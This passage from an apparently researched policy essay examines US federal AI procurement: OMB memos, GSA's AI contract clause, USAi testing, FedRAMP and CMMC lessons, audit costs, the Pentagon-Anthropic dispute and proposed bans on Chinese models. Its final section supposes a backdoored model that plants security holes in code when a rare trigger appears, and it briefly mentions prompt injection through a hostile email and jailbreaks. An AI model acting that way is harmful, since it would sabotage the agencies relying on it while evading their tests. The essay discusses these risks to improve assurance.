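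In M-25-21, OMB sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it in conditions that reflect its expected use. It must also write an impact assessment and have it reviewed by someone in the agency who didn't work on the system. After that, it must monitor the system, train its operators, keep human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. An agency that can't see the model's code or data may test it by sending queries, or by giving test data to the vendor and getting the results back. The second method is much weaker because the vendor runs the test and sees the test data.

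Agencies had a year to show that they were following these practices, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. National Law Review reports that agencies must stop or pause any high-impact use that falls short. An agency can grant a waiver, but it must report the waiver to OMB and disclose it publicly, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*.

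OMB's memo M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), applies these ideas to contracts. OECD (2026) describes it as covering the whole purchasing process, starting with market research. Agencies should test proposed systems where practicable and write contracts that let them keep testing after the award. They should also avoid depending on a single vendor, since an agency that can't switch can do little about a bad test result.

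Much of this continues Biden-era policy. The 2024 memo that M-25-21 replaced, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, also required testing, impact assessments and monitoring. It had separate categories for AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety, which M-25-21 merged. M-25-21 also dropped the requirements that agencies look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination and, where practicable, let people opt out of AI in favour of a human. The 2024 memo had encouraged agencies buying generative AI to require the results of internal or external testing, including red-teaming. The 2025 memos omit this passage, which was the closest to a federal request for red-team reports.

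Whether a use counts as high-impact also depends on what the agency does with the model rather than on the model's capabilities. Drafting routine letters with a frontier model isn't a high-impact use, even if the model could help someone attack a power grid. Most of the dangers that CAISI and METR look for therefore don't affect whether the memos require a test.

A third memo, M-26-04, followed in December 2025. It implements Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI", which allows agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles" of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Vendors must supply documents such as a model card, which summarizes how the developer built and evaluated the model.

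M-25-21 and M-25-22 don't cover national security systems, but Congress has set some terms for the Pentagon in its annual defence authorisation acts. The act for 2026 requires the department to write requirements for protecting the AI it buys from threats such as tampering and model theft, and to put them into contracts. It also orders the department to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems, and sets up a team to write, by June 2027, a common framework for assessing AI models. Once written, that framework could become a shared acceptance test for the government's largest buyer.

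### The General Services Administration's AI clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies can order from. On 6 March 2026, it released a draft clause for AI. *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026), by the law firm Burr & Forman, calls the clause the most comprehensive attempt yet to define AI contractors' duties.

GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have let agencies run automated tests on the working product at any time, using their own benchmarks, which the government could keep secret. Vendors would have had to supply the tools for this. Before replacing a model, a vendor would also have had to make reasonable efforts to offer access to both versions for 30 days, or 15 days for a minor update.

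Even 15 days is enough for a useful comparison. To detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% with 80% power, an agency would need about 680 test cases for each version (7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025), and a program could run them in a day. Red-teaming the new version would take longer.

Industry objected to much of the draft, including a ban on all foreign AI components. GSA extended the comment period to 3 April and postponed the clause, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). It published a narrower version in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that this version covered only language models that process government data and would not require vendors to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*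 (Will, 2026) names Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the critics in a second round of comments.

GSA then put the clause into use before completing a formal rulemaking, by issuing it as a class deviation, an approved departure from the normal regulations, effective 19 October 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that contracting officers could use the clause immediately and could add it to existing contracts. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* says that GSA planned to add the clause to its main catalogue of contracts, the Multiple Award Schedule, on 6 November.

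The final clause keeps the government's right to run automated assessments of bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor the government chooses. Vendors must report within seven days any material change that substantially weakens safeguards or makes outputs less truthful. If the government ends an order because the vendor broke the contract, the clause caps the vendor's liability for the cost of removing the system at 25% of the order's value.

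The clause doesn't require a red-team report, an audit or any test before the award, and it sets no pass mark. The government may suspend a model "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed the problem. The clause lets the government test a model but doesn't tie suspension to the results, so an agency could ignore a terrible result or suspend a model that had passed every test.

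*'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the removal of most of the language on unbiased AI principles, which she considers unworkable. But vendors must still supply documents and testing methods related to those principles on request. The article also reports that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. The unclear term is a practical problem for testers too, because evaluators who understand it differently will give the same model different scores.

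### USAi: a shared platform without a pass mark

GSA also runs USAi, a platform where federal employees can try models from several developers. As of December 2025, the suppliers included Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI (FedTech, 2025). According to GSA, one of its officials said at the launch that employees could use USAi to explore models "prior to making procurement decisions".

On 18 March 2026 CAISI agreed to help GSA with the testing. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes plans for guidelines on assessing models before deployment and tools for measuring them afterwards. CAISI supplies methods and software, GSA uses them to evaluate models on the platform, and each agency tests the models on its own work. GSA says the two organisations will also write checklists for agencies and run hands-on tests in real federal workflows.

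Agencies could compare models much more reliably by pooling their tests. Suppose a parks agency tries two models on 200 of its own tasks, and they score 88% and 84%. The 95% margin on the difference is about 7 points, so the result doesn't reliably show which model is better. If ten agencies with similar tasks pooled 200 each and got the same scores, the margin would fall to about 2 points and the difference would be clear. Few agencies have the resources to write 2,000 good test cases alone.

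The agreement has no direct effect on purchases. GSA hasn't said that a model must reach a given score to appear on USAi, or that an agency must test a model there before buying it. In early December 2026, NIST's news list for the centre showed no results from the platform. The agreement and the contract clause would work better together. CAISI could supply the tests that the clause allows GSA to run. GSA could publish the results for every model on USAi and require a retest after each major update. This would give buyers comparable scores even if GSA set no pass mark.

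GSA has also decided to charge for USAi, which was originally free, according to GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors*. A fee could discourage testing by small agencies, which have the fewest in-house specialists.

### Lessons from cybersecurity contracts

FedTech describes USAi as compliant with FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program. Compliance means the cloud service meets federal security rules, but it doesn't mean anyone has tested how well the service's models resist manipulation. FedRAMP's method of approving cloud services could also work for AI, however.

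Under FedRAMP, a cloud company hires an accredited assessor, which tests the service's security controls and reports to both the company and the government. Schoemaker notes that the government still decides whether to approve the service. Since December 2022, the law has required agencies to presume that an existing FedRAMP assessment is adequate, so that one agency can reuse another's work.

The evidence on FedRAMP is mixed. The Government Accountability Office (2024), Congress's auditor, found in *Cloud Security* that major agencies' use of FedRAMP authorisations rose by about 60% between 2019 and 2023, and that costs ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions. Authorisation commonly took a year or more, which is longer than many frontier models stay on sale. In 2025 GSA began FedRAMP 20x, an overhaul that replaces much of the paperwork with automated checks, and GSA gave priority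 to AI chat services.

The strongest reason to copy FedRAMP is that agencies can reuse its assessments. If an assessment costs $1 million, 15 agencies would spend $15 million commissioning their own, but only about $67,000 each if they shared one. For AI, agencies could share only some results. The risk that a thief could steal the model's weights is the same for every agency, while accuracy on medical files matters to only a few. Agencies could sensibly share one assessment of the model and its developer, then each run a short acceptance test. However, FedRAMP shares a weakness with the Illinois audit law, because the company chooses and pays its assessor.

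The Pentagon at first let suppliers declare that they met its cybersecurity rules, without requiring an outside check, and many of the declarations were wrong. In 2019 an audit of nine contractors found that they were missing many of the required controls, including some of the most basic. In a 2022 survey of 300 defence suppliers, 70% claimed to comply on the basis of a self-assessment but only 13% met the minimum, so fewer than one in five of the claims can have been true.

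The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which outside assessors would certify suppliers. The first plan covered 221,286 companies. After heavy criticism, the department reduced the number needing an outside audit to 78,085. Frank Kendall, who later became Secretary of the Air Force, had objected that private assessors would decide who could bid for government work.

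Schoemaker reports estimated costs of $14,300 a year for a self-assessment and $37,000 for an outside assessment with certification. Across 80,000 companies, the $22,700 difference comes to about $1.8 billion a year. CMMC was also slow to take effect, since the Pentagon announced it in 2019 and began putting it into contracts in November 2025. The phase that makes outside certification common was scheduled for November 2026.

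Schoemaker concludes that the government should scale verification to risk and reserve audits for the systems that could do the most harm. He criticises the 2024 memo for having only two categories, which could put an assembly-line sorting arm and a missile guidance system under the same minimum rules. This criticism applies even more strongly to the 2025 memo, which has only one category. A better scheme might accept a vendor's own test report for a letter-drafting tool, require a shared assessment and an agency test for a system that helps decide benefits, and add independent red-teaming for an agent that can change government records.

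He also thinks outside assessment would be easier for AI than it was for CMMC. CMMC assessors had to examine the practices of tens of thousands of companies, whereas an AI assessor could examine one product that many agencies use. His argument is convincing for frontier models, because few companies make them, but less so for the many products that other companies build on those models, each with its own instructions, data and permissions.

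The people who write and manage the contracts also need training. The Pentagon's cybersecurity rules became mandatory for suppliers in 2017, but the Pentagon didn't formally require training for its own staff until 2020. An untrained contracting officer might accept a red-team report on the wrong version of a model because the report was long and came from a well-known firm.

### How much leverage a contract gives

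Brundage and colleagues estimated that an audit at the lowest of their four assurance levels costs $300,000 to $600,000. A buyer's ability to insist on an audit depends largely on the size of the contract. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Contract | Value | Cost of a $300,000 audit | Cost of a $600,000 audit |
|---|---|---|---|
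| Pentagon agreement with a frontier developer | Up to $200 million | 0.15% of the contract | 0.3% |
| Medium-sized contract (illustrative) | $5 million | 6% | 12% |
| Small vendor's contract (illustrative) | $500,000 | 60% | 120% |
| Promotional offer of 2025 | $1 | 300,000 times the price | 600,000 times |

The price of an audit is not a serious objection for the largest contracts. For the audit fee to stay below 1% of the contract's value, the contract would need to be worth at least $30–60 million.

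An audit requirement applied to every vendor would drive small firms out of the market. Even a $37,000 certification like CMMC's would take 7.4% of a $500,000 contract, possibly most of the profit. But a small firm that builds a product on a frontier model shouldn't have to audit the model. It could rely on an audit of the developer and test only what it had added. If 100 such firms relied on one $600,000 audit, the cost would be $6,000 per firm. The developer would need to let the agencies buying from these firms see enough of the audit to rely on it, but most current contracts with assessors are confidential.

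In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to federal agencies at a promotional price of $1, and Google offered Gemini for 47 cents per agency. The companies wanted users and future contracts, so the government still had some influence over them, but it could not threaten to withhold meaningful revenue. An agency that gets a product almost free may also feel it has little right to demand an expensive audit. The low prices also let agencies skip a competitive purchase, when they would normally compare the vendors' evidence.

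OpenAI's offer was for one year, and some newer deals look more like ordinary sales. Konkel (2026), in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*, describes an October 2026 deal with (US)AI, a Maryland firm that is separate from the USAi platform despite the similar name. The firm will offer discounts on software licences and pilots until 30 September 2028. Once agencies pay a real price again, they can make part of the payment depend on testing.

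Even a large contract gives the government limited leverage over a whole company. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $200 million contract is worth 1% of a year's sales. The developer would probably accept a $600,000 audit to win the contract, but not a rule that delayed every commercial release by three months. Federal rules can still affect what companies do outside their government contracts. Schoemaker notes that companies often extend practices adopted for government work to their other customers, and that NIST's cybersecurity framework became a de facto standard worldwide partly in this way.

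### Proposals for using it

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, has called for red-teaming AI systems before the government buys them. Brundage and colleagues propose that large customers and insurers require audits before buying or insuring frontier AI. Red-teaming can show, for example, that a particular product leaks files when it reads a hostile email, while an audit can show that the developer ignores its own safety rules. Agencies can share an audit more easily, because red-teaming has to match each agency's configuration.

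An agency could also require the vendor to carry insurance against ordinary losses from its AI product, such as a wrongly paid claim. If the insurer charged less for audited models, the agency wouldn't need experts of its own to judge the audit.

Bug bounties need less money than either. An agency could require a vendor to accept reports of jailbreaks, confirm receipt within a few days and promise not to punish researchers who follow the rules. Since several large developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, the requirement would change their practice at little cost.

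Sceptics reasonably worry that vendors will produce paperwork instead of improving security. The survey of defence suppliers supports this concern, and the GSA clause already relies on subcontractors' attestations and documented due diligence. Spot checks would help. If a vendor misreported a tenth of its test results and the agency reran 20 of them at random, it would have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of picking at least one false result. Because a model's answers vary, the agency would have to repeat each test several times before accusing the vendor of dishonesty.

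Some companies want clearer limits on the government's power as a buyer. In *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026), ACT asked GSA to tie the clause to the data's sensitivity and to give vendors time to correct a problem. Both suggestions are consistent with the argument for scaling verification to risk.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can use procurement to punish a company as well as to avoid buying unsafe AI. The main example is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which began when the company sought assurances that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Such a designation can end the company's own contract and also stop other contractors from using its product in their work for the Pentagon.

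The government holds that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. It also argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, since the military might depend on a system that the company could alter. Anthropic argued that current models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that the government was punishing the company for saying what it would not support.

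The courts have split. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Four days later, Anthropic signed the White House accord. The company asked for a rehearing on 13 October, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026) reports that the majority accepted the government's security argument and that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

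The government has good reason to control changes to a model that soldiers rely on. But every vendor that hosts or updates its own model can alter it, so the argument would apply to Anthropic's rivals as well. Testing and contract terms can also reduce the risk. The Pentagon could run a fixed copy of the model on its own isolated computers, approve each update and rerun its acceptance tests before switching. If those controls would have been enough, the designation went further than security required.

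GSA's March draft, which followed the dispute, could have brought the same issue into ordinary contracts. It gave the government a licence to use AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred systems from refusing to answer because of the vendor's own policies. Read literally, this could have forced vendors to remove some of the safeguards that other agencies' tests are meant to strengthen. The June version limited the licence to the purposes of each contract.

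GovWin IQ reports that the Pentagon has an agreement with eight AI vendors for its classified networks. Having several vendors protects the department from dependence on one of them, but also makes it easier to punish one for political reasons. Fear of such punishment could weaken testing, because a company that expects officials to use its admissions against it will disclose fewer of its models' failures. Officials could reduce that fear by stating in advance which test results justify a suspension, giving the vendor written reasons and letting it reply. GSA's June draft required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before the government could end a contract for breaking the unbiased AI principles. Such protections matter more now that the government has the right to suspend a model at any time.

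### Excluding Chinese models

Some lawmakers would exclude models by country of origin. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees called for a ban on Chinese AI models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) reports that they named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the American users. These companies like the models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairmen warn that removing the models later would take years, and want the government to support American open models as an alternative.

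GSA's March draft banned foreign AI outright, while the June version asked contractors to use American models as much as possible. Under the final clause, contractors don't have to pass the foreign-control requirements on to suppliers of fully open models, whose code and training data are public as well as their weights. This exception doesn't cover models with only public weights, such as the leading Chinese ones. The clause also excludes AI that a contractor uses only internally, so a ban on all use in federal contract work could apply much more widely than the clause does.

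A ban is easier to justify for hidden back doors than for weak safeguards. An agency can measure how often a model obeys malicious requests and add its own filters, but a back door can be hard to find. Suppose a model inserts a security hole into the code it writes only when it sees a particular trigger, which appears in one request in a million. An agency that ran 10,000 random tests would have about a 1% chance of including the trigger. Even if CAISI found no back door in a model, an agency would have little assurance that none existed.

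Origin is an imperfect guide to this risk, since an attacker could also plant a back door in an American model by tampering with its training data. A ban would be hard to enforce too, because a company can retrain a Chinese model, rename it and sell it inside a larger product, and the buyer may never learn where it came from. Agencies would first need to require vendors to disclose the base model of every product. Disclosure would also help with testing, because agencies could trace a flaw in one model to all the products built on it. The government could then limit the ban to systems that write its software or connect to its sensitive networks, where a back door would do the most damage, and rely on testing elsewhere.
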